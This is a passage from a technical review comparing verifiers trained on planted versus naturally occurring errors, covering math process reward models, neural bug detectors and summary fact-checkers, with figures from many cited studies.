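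PRM800K's advantage is also hard to attribute to a stronger solver, because its solver was not especially strong compared with the others. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the most common answer among 1,860 solutions by their generator was right on 69.6% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 83.6% of the same sample with a single answer, according to *ScalePRM*. Yet a verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions by that model and its relatives, with completion labels, scored only 40.2 on ProcessBench.

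### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

Completion labels are least reliable for mistakes that still lead to the right final answer, either because a later step cancels the mistake or because the mistake never affected the result. A completer that continues from such a step will often reach the right answer too, so the step is labeled "correct" despite the mistake.

Wrong steps in solutions that reach the right final answer are more common on harder problems. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers on only these flawed solutions. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 1.2%, and one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

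Best-of-N tests don't reveal this weakness because they count only final answers. When verifiers chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one trained on Qwen2-Math solutions with completion labels did best, averaging 65.9% across seven problem sets. The one trained on PRM800K was second worst at 64.9%, ahead of only Math-Shepherd's. A simple majority vote scored higher than all of them, at 66.2%. Rejecting a right answer for its bad reasoning does not raise a verifier's score on such a test and may lower it.

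Zhang and colleagues released a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on a larger dataset to which they had applied the agreement filter. It located 56.0% of these errors on Omni-MATH and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench overall, 17 points above the PRM800K baseline. With cleaner labels and more data, training on solutions by open Qwen models produced a much better verifier than training on PRM800K.

That result has a confound, however. By the counts in ProcessBench, Qwen models wrote two-thirds of the benchmark's faulty solutions. About a fifth of the faulty solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which also generated solutions for the released verifier's training data. The verifier was therefore tested partly on models whose solutions it had been trained on, unlike the PRM800K baseline.

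*ScalePRM* varied the labels without changing the solver. Rahman and colleagues had their judging model mark each step either once or 16 times, taking the majority vote of the 16. Voting raised the labels' agreement with human annotation from 76% to 89% of steps, and the trained verifier's ProcessBench score from 63.9 to 67.5. Even the verifier trained on single judgements beat the PRM800K baseline, although it was larger than the baseline and of a different type.

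*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) removes all the labels from PRM800K. For each possible position of the first error, a language model computes the probability of a sequence of "correct" marks followed by an "incorrect" one at that position. It scores several solutions together, and a new verifier learns to pick the most probable positions. This verifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on ProcessBench than the same language model scoring each solution separately. The language model must therefore already contain some of what verifiers seem to learn from labelled errors.

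### Verifiers that reason before judging

Most of the process reward models in the ProcessBench table score each step without writing anything. The prompted models can work through a step before they judge it, which may help explain why they did better. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier called ThinkPRM to work through steps before judging them, too.

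ThinkPRM was trained on about 1,000 written checks of PRM800K solutions, covering some 8,000 steps. A reasoning model wrote the checks, and only those whose verdicts matched the human labels were kept. ThinkPRM used only 1% of PRM800K's labels, yet it outperformed scoring verifiers trained on the whole dataset, including on ProcessBench. It also outperformed them outside mathematics, by 8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 4.5 points on programming problems.

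Both kinds of verifier learned from solutions by the same generator, so ThinkPRM's lead can't come from better negative examples. ThinkPRM narrows the gap by using its base model's reasoning ability, which takes computing time on every check. The small training set mostly teaches the model to apply that ability to verification.

*GenPRM* (2025) also suggests that weak solvers' errors can be good enough to train a verifier. Its verifier learned from 23,000 examples, with labels from both completions and a judge. The examples were built from the solutions of a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the fairly easy problems in MATH. The verifier writes out its reasoning and runs code to check calculations. On ProcessBench, it beat earlier process reward models with fewer than 72 billion parameters.

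### Where a benchmark's errors come from

The choice of errors also affects how verifiers rank. PRMBench, another test of step-by-step verification, uses a language model to insert mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K. *Hard2Verify* argues that inserted mistakes may not resemble those that models make naturally.

ProcessBench and PRMBench rank at least one pair of verifiers differently. R-PRM, a verifier that reasons before judging, scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, below the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' released verifier of the same size, but it scored higher on PRMBench. PRMBench's planted errors may not be the reason, since the benchmarks also differ in their problems and scoring rules. Still, a good PRMBench score is weak evidence that a verifier will catch natural errors.

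*Hard2Verify* took its errors from frontier models instead. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter verifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 when it had to find the first error in those models' solutions. The score may have dropped because the verifier learned from weaker models' solutions, but Hard2Verify's problems were also harder, most asked for proofs or other open-ended answers, and annotators failed any step without enough justification.

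The scores of general-purpose models prompted to judge the solutions fell at least as far. With single answers on both benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B went from 58.5 to 16.4 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55.1 to 2.5. Neither model had learned verification from Zhang and colleagues' training set, so the errors in that set can't explain their decline. We can therefore infer little from the trained verifier's 41-point drop about the effect of the errors it was trained on.

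*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that a verifier trained against deliberately deceptive steps stays useful as solvers get stronger, but such training changes the kind of error as well as its source.

### Changing the solver

No fully crossed comparison of a weaker and a stronger solver seems to have been published for process reward models in mathematics.

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers on 400,000 examples each from PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and a filtered combination of the two. The verifier trained on the combination did best. The datasets differ in solver, labelling method and mix of problems, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the solver.

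RLHFlow trained some verifiers on solutions by Mistral-7B, which solves 28.4% of MATH problems in one attempt, and others on solutions by DeepSeek-7B, which solves 38.4%. All the verifiers then chose among 1,024 DeepSeek-7B solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

| Verifier and test set | Trained on DeepSeek's solutions | Trained on Mistral's solutions |
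|---|---|---|
| Process verifier, MATH | 58.1% | 56.9% |
| Process verifier, GSM8K | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Outcome verifier, MATH | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Outcome verifier, GSM8K | 93.4% | 90.3% |

The process verifier scored about one point lower on each test when it was trained on examples from the weaker solver. The outcome verifier, which scores whole solutions, did three points worse on GSM8K but 2.5 points better on MATH. If the MATH test used the common 500-problem sample, each MATH score has a standard error of about two points, so the differences there may be noise. A majority vote reached 57.4% on MATH, and most of these verifiers did not improve on that.

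RLHFlow's results don't include the reverse test, in which DeepSeek-trained verifiers choose among Mistral's solutions. They also measure final-answer accuracy, which is a poor guide to how many errors a verifier catches. ProcessBench directly tests how well the same two process verifiers find errors. The DeepSeek-trained verifier scored 3.1 points higher on OlympiadBench and 1.1 points higher on Omni-MATH, but 11.6 points lower on GSM8K. Training on the stronger solver's errors may have helped a little on hard problems, though both verifiers scored below 17 on them.

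*PRM-BAS* (2025) ran part of the opposite test on problems with images. Its verifier guides a model's search for a solution by scoring possible next steps. The weaker of two solvers, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 62.3% accuracy with a verifier trained on its own solutions, 61.1% with one trained on solutions from the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 62.4% with one trained on both. Here, too, the mismatch lowered accuracy by about a point, but *PRM-BAS* did not test the verifiers trained on a single solver's solutions with the stronger solver.

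The solver's family may matter more than its strength. *PRM-BAS* trained its verifier on solutions from both Qwen models and also tested it on four models that had contributed none of them. These four models happen to form two pairs with almost equal starting accuracy.

| Solver | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 43.5% | 54.8% | 11.3 |
| InternVL2-2B | 43.4% | 50.9% | 7.5 |
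| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.1% | 60.7% | 6.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.9% | 56.9% | 3.0 |

In both pairs, the Qwen model gained about four points more. *PRM-BAS* attributes this to InternVL's unfamiliar writing style, though the search may also have been able to find more correct solutions with the Qwen models.

Other work finds that verifiers transfer poorly between solvers. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports this for several open process reward models, especially on harder tasks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an accuracy drop of up to 7% when one type of reward model judged a different solver's responses. It treats unfamiliar responses and unfamiliar questions as separate causes of verifier failure.

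The mismatch can also cause trouble when the training errors come from the stronger model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier on PRM800K, a set of human-labeled GPT-4 solutions, and used it to choose among solutions by a version of Google's PaLM 2. Even simple best-of-N selection picked solutions that scored well because of the verifier's mistakes. Snell and colleagues suspected the cause was that GPT-4's solutions were too different from PaLM 2's, but they didn't test this. They replaced the human labels with new ones made from PaLM 2's own completions. Some developers also update the process reward model while the solver is still training.

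## Errors planted by a program in arithmetic, Sudoku and code

When a program plants the errors, researchers know exactly which mistakes a training set contains, so they can compare them with the mistakes a model makes on its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, made this comparison using small models that had to notice and repair mistakes in their own working, so the same network was both generator and verifier.

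Reinforcement learning can teach a model to correct itself, but it takes a lot of computing. Wu and colleagues hoped to teach the same skill with less, using a method from self-driving cars in which developers randomly shift the camera's position during training and teach the driving model to steer back into its lane.

### Planting the mistakes

The team trained three models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained two versions of each model for each task. One version learned only from correct worked solutions. The other learned from a set in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained one to four errors planted at random steps.

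The researchers read through mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions, and used them to choose six types of multiplication error to plant. They tuned the frequency of each type based on the accuracy of a separate model, gemma-2-2b.

| Planted error | Share in addition steps | Share in other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carry wrongly added or left out | 50% | none |
| Two neighbouring digits replaced at random | 20% | 40% |
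| One digit replaced at random | 12.5% | 25% |
| One digit replaced by another within 2 of it | 12.5% | 25% |
| Random number from −10 to 10 added | 2.5% | 5% |
| Random number from −100 to 100 added | 2.5% | 5% |

Every step in the correct Sudoku solutions filled a cell that had only one possible number left. Half the planted Sudoku errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers.

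To work out 1234 × 5678, a solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adds up the results. The first addition is 9,872 + 86,380. In its leftmost column, 8 plus the carried 1 makes 9, and a planted carry error turns that 9 into a 10. The program then replaces the addition with three lines:

1. 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 (the planted error)
2. "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 (the original step)

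Ordinary training would teach the model to write all three lines, including the wrong one. Wu and colleagues avoided this by masking the loss on the planted error. If $w_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of one), the model minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the planted error and 1 for the rest of the solution. The model still reads the wrong line before predicting the next two, so it can learn to announce and correct the mistake without learning to make it.

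### Planted and natural errors compared

To test a trained model, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the next line announced a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right. Some of the errors were planted by the program, and the others were natural errors made by the version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

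| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In multiplication, Qwen2.5 kept most of its ability to recognize errors, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. For 38% of its natural errors, it flagged a mistake but failed to correct it. In a quarter of all uncorrected cases, it repeated the same wrong step.

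The planted errors raised final accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, they raised it by only about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, and not at all for gemma-3.

To check whether the program had planted the wrong mistakes, Wu and colleagues tested whether it could reproduce models' own errors in multiplication. They took 100 faulty solutions from each model, stopped each one just before its first error, and ran the program 10,000 times at that step. The program produced the model's exact wrong line at least once for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 99.0% of gemma-3's and 96.0% of Llama-3.2's.

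For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the program had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact line in a single attempt, so many of these matches were not due to luck. The addition above shows how one wrong number can be so likely. The carry error applies only to columns that sum to 9 or 10, and 9,872 + 86,380 has only one such column, so at least half the errors planted in this addition would be 106,252.

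The team did not run such a test for Sudoku, where Qwen2.5's recognition fell furthest. Missing error types may partly explain that drop, but they can hardly explain the drop in multiplication.

### Why coverage was not enough

The coverage test takes steps where the model went wrong and checks whether the program could make the same mistake there. It doesn't show how often the training set contained errors at steps like those. The program chose at random which steps to corrupt, and most steps are easy for a model like Qwen2.5, which solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions alone.

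The recognition rates give a lower limit on how much the two kinds of error differ. Let $M$ be the set of errors, each in its context, that a trained model fails to recognise. Let $q(M)$ be their share of planted errors and $p(M)$ their share of natural ones. For gemma-3 in multiplication,

$$\frac{p(M)}{q(M)}=\frac{0.80}{0.17}\approx 4.7,$$

so the errors it misses are nearly five times as common among natural errors as among planted ones. For Qwen2.5 the ratio is above 40, because it missed 22% of natural errors and less than half a percent of planted ones. Coverage only means that $q$ is above zero for almost every natural error, which is compatible with ratios this large.

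Coverage would be enough only with unlimited training data. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but training included about 100,000 planted errors, so the model had to recognise most natural errors by generalising from other sums.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context. A model drops carries in particular sums that are hard for it, not at random, and randomly planted errors seldom fall in those sums. If this is the whole explanation, planting more errors at the hard steps should fix the problem.

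A second explanation is that the same network makes and checks the step, so it may repeat its mistake, as Jin and colleagues' models often did when they answered a question again. But when a program plants an error on an easy step, the network can compare the line with its own correct answer. The second explanation fits both the repeated wrong steps and the finding that adding randomness to the model's output hardly changed its correction rate, which suggests that the model still gave the wrong step the highest probability.

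Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar drop in models trained from scratch on artificial school-math problems. These models' most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before they had the numbers it depends on. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had made this mistake, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time. The drop could be because the probe relied on the same internal state that had led to the mistake, or because the mistakes were unusually hard cases.

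Work by Ye and colleagues also suggests that planted errors can teach self-correction under the right conditions. When they planted errors and corrections throughout the pretraining data, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to 94%. Adding the same kind of data later, by fine-tuning only a small part of the network, brought no significant gain. Fine-tuning the whole network worked, but it needed about as much training as starting over. The planted mistakes also matched the models' most common natural mistake, which is easier to arrange in an artificial task with one main way to go wrong.

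Models are also less likely to correct errors in text presented as their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's reply and tested 14 open models. On average, they reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference.

That reluctance can't explain Wu and colleagues' result, because the planted and natural errors both appeared in the model's own working. Attributing natural errors to someone else also does little to help models catch them. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

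### An experiment to separate the explanations

Wu and colleagues did not test one model on another's natural errors, a comparison that would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could take two models, A and B, that are about equally accurate and learn from the same planted errors. They could collect A's natural errors on problems that B solves, and B's on problems that A solves, then test both models on all of these errors. They would also plant a different wrong answer at each step where a model had gone wrong.

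| Errors shown to model A | If unfamiliar contexts are the cause | If checking its own work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A's natural errors | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| B's natural errors | Mostly missed | Mostly caught |
| Other wrong answers at the steps where A failed | Mostly missed | Caught more often |

The last row is the least decisive because A's wrong calculation also disagrees with the planted answer, so A may reject the step for a bad reason. A further test would be to add A's natural errors to both models' training data. If B then caught A's new errors and A still missed them, better training examples alone would not fix A's failure to catch its own errors.

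A separate verifier would probably help, since models tend to accept their own errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, checks by a model from another family brought the largest gains, but those verifiers were not specially trained on planted errors. A separate verifier trained on randomly planted errors could still miss natural ones, because its training data would contain few errors in the places where generators go wrong.

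### Bug detectors trained on planted bugs

Bug detection in software can test this, because the neural networks trained to find bugs did not write the code they check. Real bugs with reliable labels are scarce, so researchers have usually made training examples by changing a variable, an operator or the order of a function's arguments in working code.

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, a system that trains two networks together. A selector chooses which bug to plant in a Python function, and a detector tries to locate and repair it. The selector learns to choose bugs that are hard for the detector. The researchers measured progress on randomly planted bugs and on 2,374 real bugs from the history of public Python packages.

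The best detector located and repaired the bug, or correctly reported that there was none, in 70.3% of the functions in the test with planted bugs. It located and repaired only 26.4% of the real bugs. When the team used it to scan popular packages, 19 of the 1,000 warnings they examined identified real bugs.

Allamanis and colleagues kept only real bugs that their planting rules could have produced, so coverage was complete. The mix of bug types doesn't explain the fall either, because within every type the share of bugs the detector located was less than half as large for real bugs as for planted ones. For wrong variables, it located 35% of real bugs and 85% of planted ones. A network can therefore fail on covered errors even when someone else made them.

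Real bugs may simply be harder to catch, though. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that programmers find most mistakes of this sort when they test their own code, so the ones left in a public repository are those they missed.

Choosing difficult bugs to plant helped a little. A detector trained with the selector repaired 24.2% of real bugs, compared with 21.2% for one trained on randomly planted bugs, though the two scored almost the same on planted bugs. The selector's bugs were hard to find but still unrealistic in some ways. For example, the selector planted too many swapped arguments and wrong constants, and too few wrong comparison operators.

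### A second round of training on real bugs

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, tested a detector that was nearly perfect at finding planted mistakes in variable use. When they replaced the planted bugs in its test set with real ones, the share it caught fell by 56%. When they also added enough correct code to make bugs as rare as they are in practice, only 3% of its warnings were right.

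To fix this, they trained the detector in two phases. For variable mistakes, it learned first from 147,409 planted bugs and an equal number of correct functions, then from 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions. As a control, they trained another detector whose second phase had the same proportion of correct code but used planted bugs instead of real ones.

The table shows how each detector did on real bugs from other repositories. The test set for variable mistakes contained 61,539 correct functions, and the set for operator mistakes contained 41,303. The counts are calculated from the rates that He and colleagues report.

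| Training | Wrong variables caught, of 336 | False alarms | Wrong operators caught, of 491 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Planted and real bugs mixed | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Planted, then planted among mostly correct code | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Planted, then real among mostly correct code | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

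The last two rows isolate the effect of the training bugs better than Wu and colleagues' study does, because the network, the test and the proportion of correct code stay the same. For variables, training on real bugs in the second phase more than doubled the number caught and reduced false alarms. For operators, it raised the number caught from 29 to 216 and the share of warnings that were right from 27% to 52%.

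Part of the operator gain comes from learning what programmers choose to fix. Python programmers often replace "==" with "is" when they compare a value with None, Python's marker for a missing value. Using "==" here usually works, but it breaks a convention. The researchers examined 100 operator warnings in current code and found that 80 were quality problems of this general kind and only 6 were actual bugs. Of 100 variable warnings, 50 were actual bugs.

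The planted bugs were still useful. When trained only on real bugs, the detector never flagged a wrong variable, presumably because 626 examples were too few to learn from. Training on all the planted and real bugs together also worked badly, because there were about 235 planted variable mistakes for every real one.

*Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) reports a similar benefit from training on planted bugs and then on real fixes, which nearly doubled an existing model's ability to locate real bugs. But how well the method works depends on the type of network. When He and colleagues applied it to an older type, the share of wrong variables caught fell from 36% to about 1%, although a much larger share of the remaining warnings were correct.

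### Planted bugs and newer models

Current language models miss far fewer bugs in short programs, but they still find planted ones easier to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code for hardware circuits. For 42 designs, they reviewed a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and a version with a single planted change. The reviewers missed the language model's bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). They wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct versions in both comparisons.

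These models had no special training on either kind of bug, so the difference reflects how hard each kind is to catch. Mahmud also found that bad labels can easily make reviewers appear to have a blind spot. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator, but an audit showed that all the apparent misses came from three correct programs that had been mislabeled as buggy.

The gap is much larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested models on proposed changes to software. The models' F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of bugs found and the share of warnings that were right, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs usually affected about five lines and followed familiar patterns. Some real bugs couldn't be judged from the proposed change alone because they depended on how much data the program would handle, which is information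 that better training examples can't supply.

A prompted model can plant bugs that look more natural than those planted by a simple program. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell such bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A verifier might still learn different things from the two kinds of bug, since a network may use differences that people don't notice.

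Developers can also let a model make bugs by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent either to plant a bug or to add a feature, and kept the features that broke existing tests. For each kind of bug, they trained a model to fix bugs, using 1,200 successful repairs. Training on repairs of the accidental bugs raised the model's success rate on 500 real software problems from 49.9% to 51.9%, while training on repairs of the deliberate ones left it at 49.9%.

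The two-point difference is about ten problems, and a smaller model got slightly worse after the same training on accidental bugs. The experiment also trained models to repair code already known to contain a bug, which is a different skill from deciding whether code has one.

Another option is to plant many bugs and keep only the most realistic. *RXSynth* (2026) cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which planted bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones made better training data than a larger, unfiltered set. In another case it cites, training on the full planted set made the final model worse.

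## Fact-checkers for summaries, tested on older and newer models

Summaries let us study errors over a longer period than arithmetic or code does, because researchers have planted errors in summaries, labelled the natural errors of several generations of summarisers, and trained verifiers on both kinds. These verifiers, or fact-checkers, judge whether an article supports everything in its summary. An unsupported claim counts as an error even if it is true.

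Most of the results below are balanced accuracies, which average a fact-checker's detection and acceptance rates. A fact-checker that guesses, or accepts everything, scores 50%.

### Errors planted by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built a fact-checker called FactCC when no large set of labelled summaries existed. Their program picked a sentence from a news article and kept it, or a paraphrase of it, as a correct example. To make an incorrect example, it swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". In one case, it changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

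The researchers chose these edits after studying summarisers' real mistakes, but some real mistakes are more complicated. One article reported the arrest of a quadriplegic man's mother. A summariser merged the two people and gave the man his mother's name and age.

FactCC was trained on about a million examples, half of them incorrect. Its balanced accuracy was 74% on 503 hand-labelled sentences from ten summarisers. The same network scored about 52% when trained on general datasets for logical inference or fact-checking. Most of FactCC's failures involved common-sense mistakes, which are easy for people to spot but hard to express as a rule.

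### Planted and real errors compared

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared planted errors with real ones in two collections of news summaries. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries compress a BBC article into one sentence and often include details that aren't in the article.

Summarisers trained on CNN/Daily Mail made errors in 14% of their summaries, mostly by garbling events when they shortened or merged sentences. On XSum, 60% of the errors by BART, a leading summariser at the time, added information missing from the article. FactCC's rules produced few garbled events, and nearly all of those came from swapped pronouns.

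The researchers then trained the same network, DAE, on three kinds of error: FactCC's edits, low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model, and natural errors that people had marked in XSum summaries. DAE checks each grammatical link between two words in a summary and rejects the summary unless the article supports every link. For the planted errors, they trained a separate version on each collection.

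| Errors used in training | New planted errors of the same kind | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | 94–95% | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 97% | 72.1% | 53.0% |
| Natural errors from XSum | not reported | 55.9% | 78.7% |

On XSum, the fact-checkers trained on planted errors did little better than guessing. Training on 2,000 human-labelled summaries worked far better, even though the planted-error sets were at least 20 times larger.

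The XSum results are nearly a crossed comparison. They lack only a score on planted errors for the fact-checker trained on natural ones. But the training sets differed in their correct examples as well as their errors. The planted-error sets treated human-written reference summaries as correct, and Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of XSum's references contain unsupported information. Fact-checkers trained on those sets may therefore have learned to accept unsupported claims.

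Natural errors from XSum were poor training data for CNN/Daily Mail, but they transferred well between summarisers within XSum. Goyal and Durrett tested DAE on four summarisers, training it with or without 200 examples from the summariser under test. It averaged about 79% with those examples and 80% without them. On summaries from BERTS2S, the only one of the four built on a pretrained language model, DAE scored 79.6% with the examples and 82.3% without them.

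Training the fact-checker without errors from the summariser that was probably the strongest did not make it worse at judging that summariser's summaries. With 300 test summaries for each summariser, gaps of two or three points could be noise. All four summarisers were also trained on XSum, which may have led them to make similar errors.

### Three generations of summarisers

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the summariser. The oldest group came mostly from systems that predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group came from early Transformers, and the newest came from BART, T5 and PEGASUS, models pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned to summarise.

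The table averages the scores of nine fact-checkers on CNN/Daily Mail and eight on XSum. The XSum average excludes DAE because DAE was trained on some of the older summarisers' output.

| Summarisers | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 72.6% | 58.3% |
| Early Transformers | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Newest | 59.8% | 60.1% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the fact-checkers' average score fell by almost 13 points from the oldest group to the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute this to obvious mistakes, such as repetition, in the older summaries. QAFactEval, the best fact-checker on the oldest group, dropped from 80.3% to 61.6% and ranked fifth on the newest. A pooled score would hide much of this drop, since about 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from the oldest group.

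The researchers set a separate cutoff for each group, so poorly chosen cutoffs can't easily explain the decline. The groups draw on different annotation projects, but scores also fell within a single project, FRANK, where eight of the fact-checkers averaged 70% on the oldest summarisers and 58% on the newest.

Nobody retrained the fact-checkers on newer errors, so these comparisons are not crossed. Newer summaries were harder to judge on CNN/Daily Mail, but the fact-checkers' training may be partly responsible. Four of the nine fact-checkers were prompts for ChatGPT, which had no special training on older summarisers' errors. Their average fell by 16 points, compared with 10 for the five specialised systems, so outdated training sets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

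On XSum, the fact-checkers' scores don't fall steadily as the summarisers get newer. DAE scored highest on the newest XSum summaries, at 73.1%, followed by the next best fact-checker at 67.0%. DAE had been trained on human-labelled errors from older XSum summarisers, and it scored only 59.4% on the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries. For DAE, training on the same kind of summary seems to have mattered more than training on recent errors.

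### Natural errors or better labels?

Planted errors can be mislabelled as well as unrealistic. The planting method Falsesum removes phrases from a human-written summary and has a model fill the gaps. In a summary about a fire engine nearly swallowed by a sinkhole, it replaced "sinkhole" with "water". The article described the sinkhole as waterlogged, so the edit did not make the summary false.

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) separated the two problems. They had five summarisers of different sizes write summaries, which a 540-billion-parameter language model labelled. They also used that model to relabel Falsesum's summaries, and flipped some labels on the model-written summaries to make those labels about as unreliable as Falsesum's original ones.

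The four training sets had 100,000 examples each, and the researchers added the same human-written inference problems to all of them. The scores below are the percent chance that a fact-checker ranks a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one.

| Summaries used in training | Labels | Large fact-checker | Small fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited human summaries | From the edits | 80.8 | 73.5 |
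| Edited human summaries | From the large model | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Written by summarisers | Deliberately made noisy | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Written by summarisers | From the large model | 86.4 | 81.9 |

With the large model's labels, switching from edited to model-written summaries raised the score by 1.1 points for the large fact-checker and 3.0 for the small one. With the noisier labels, the same switch raised it by 4.7 and 5.6 points. Poor labels therefore explain much of the apparent disadvantage of edited summaries, as they did for some of the weaker training sets in mathematics.

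This experiment tested only on natural errors, so it covers only half of a crossed comparison between planted and natural errors. It also doesn't compare weak and strong summarisers as sources of errors. In the full dataset, the smallest summariser wrote 40% of the summaries labelled unfaithful and the largest wrote 8%, because the largest made fewer mistakes.

### Training data from strong models

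Strong language models can plant errors that take closer reading to catch. For *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4 made some of the negative examples by changing the document instead of the claim. Another model first split a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined, then turned all the sentences into a document. It also wrote a second document that left out one of the sentences. The claim stayed the same, so a fact-checker had to compare it with the document to tell the two cases apart.

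The researchers trained an existing fact-checker, AlignScore, on 14,000 examples made by this method and a related one. Its balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7% across ten human-labelled test sets, none of which contained planted errors. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries written by models of BART's generation, it rose from 52.4% to 63.7%.

Both versions of the fact-checker were tested on the same summaries, so better training data can recover some of the accuracy that older fact-checkers lack on newer summaries. Some of the gain may come from the fact-checker rejecting claims more or less readily, since both versions used a fixed cutoff. The best *MiniCheck* model had 770 million parameters and averaged 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and cost less than 1/400 as much.

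*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a strong model to supply reasoning instead of errors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think judged claims from existing datasets and explained its verdicts. The researchers discarded examples if the verdict disagreed with the original label, the explanation was unhelpful, or the example added little variety. After further reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average across 12 tasks. This is a strong result for synthesised training data, but it doesn't show that a strong model's own mistakes make better negative examples.

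General-purpose models have also become much better at checking summaries. Si and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 62.3 on the CNN/Daily Mail part of the tests and GPT-5.2 scored 87.9. The summaries in that part come from systems developed around 2020, so the high score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would be as good at catching errors by current models.

### Unsupported claims by newer language models

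No study seems to have repeated Tang and colleagues' comparison with summarisers from 2025 and 2026. The nearest equivalent is Bao, Li and colleagues' *FaithBench* (2024), which contains human-labelled summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve fact-checkers scored between 45% and 58%, and *MiniCheck* reached only 55%.

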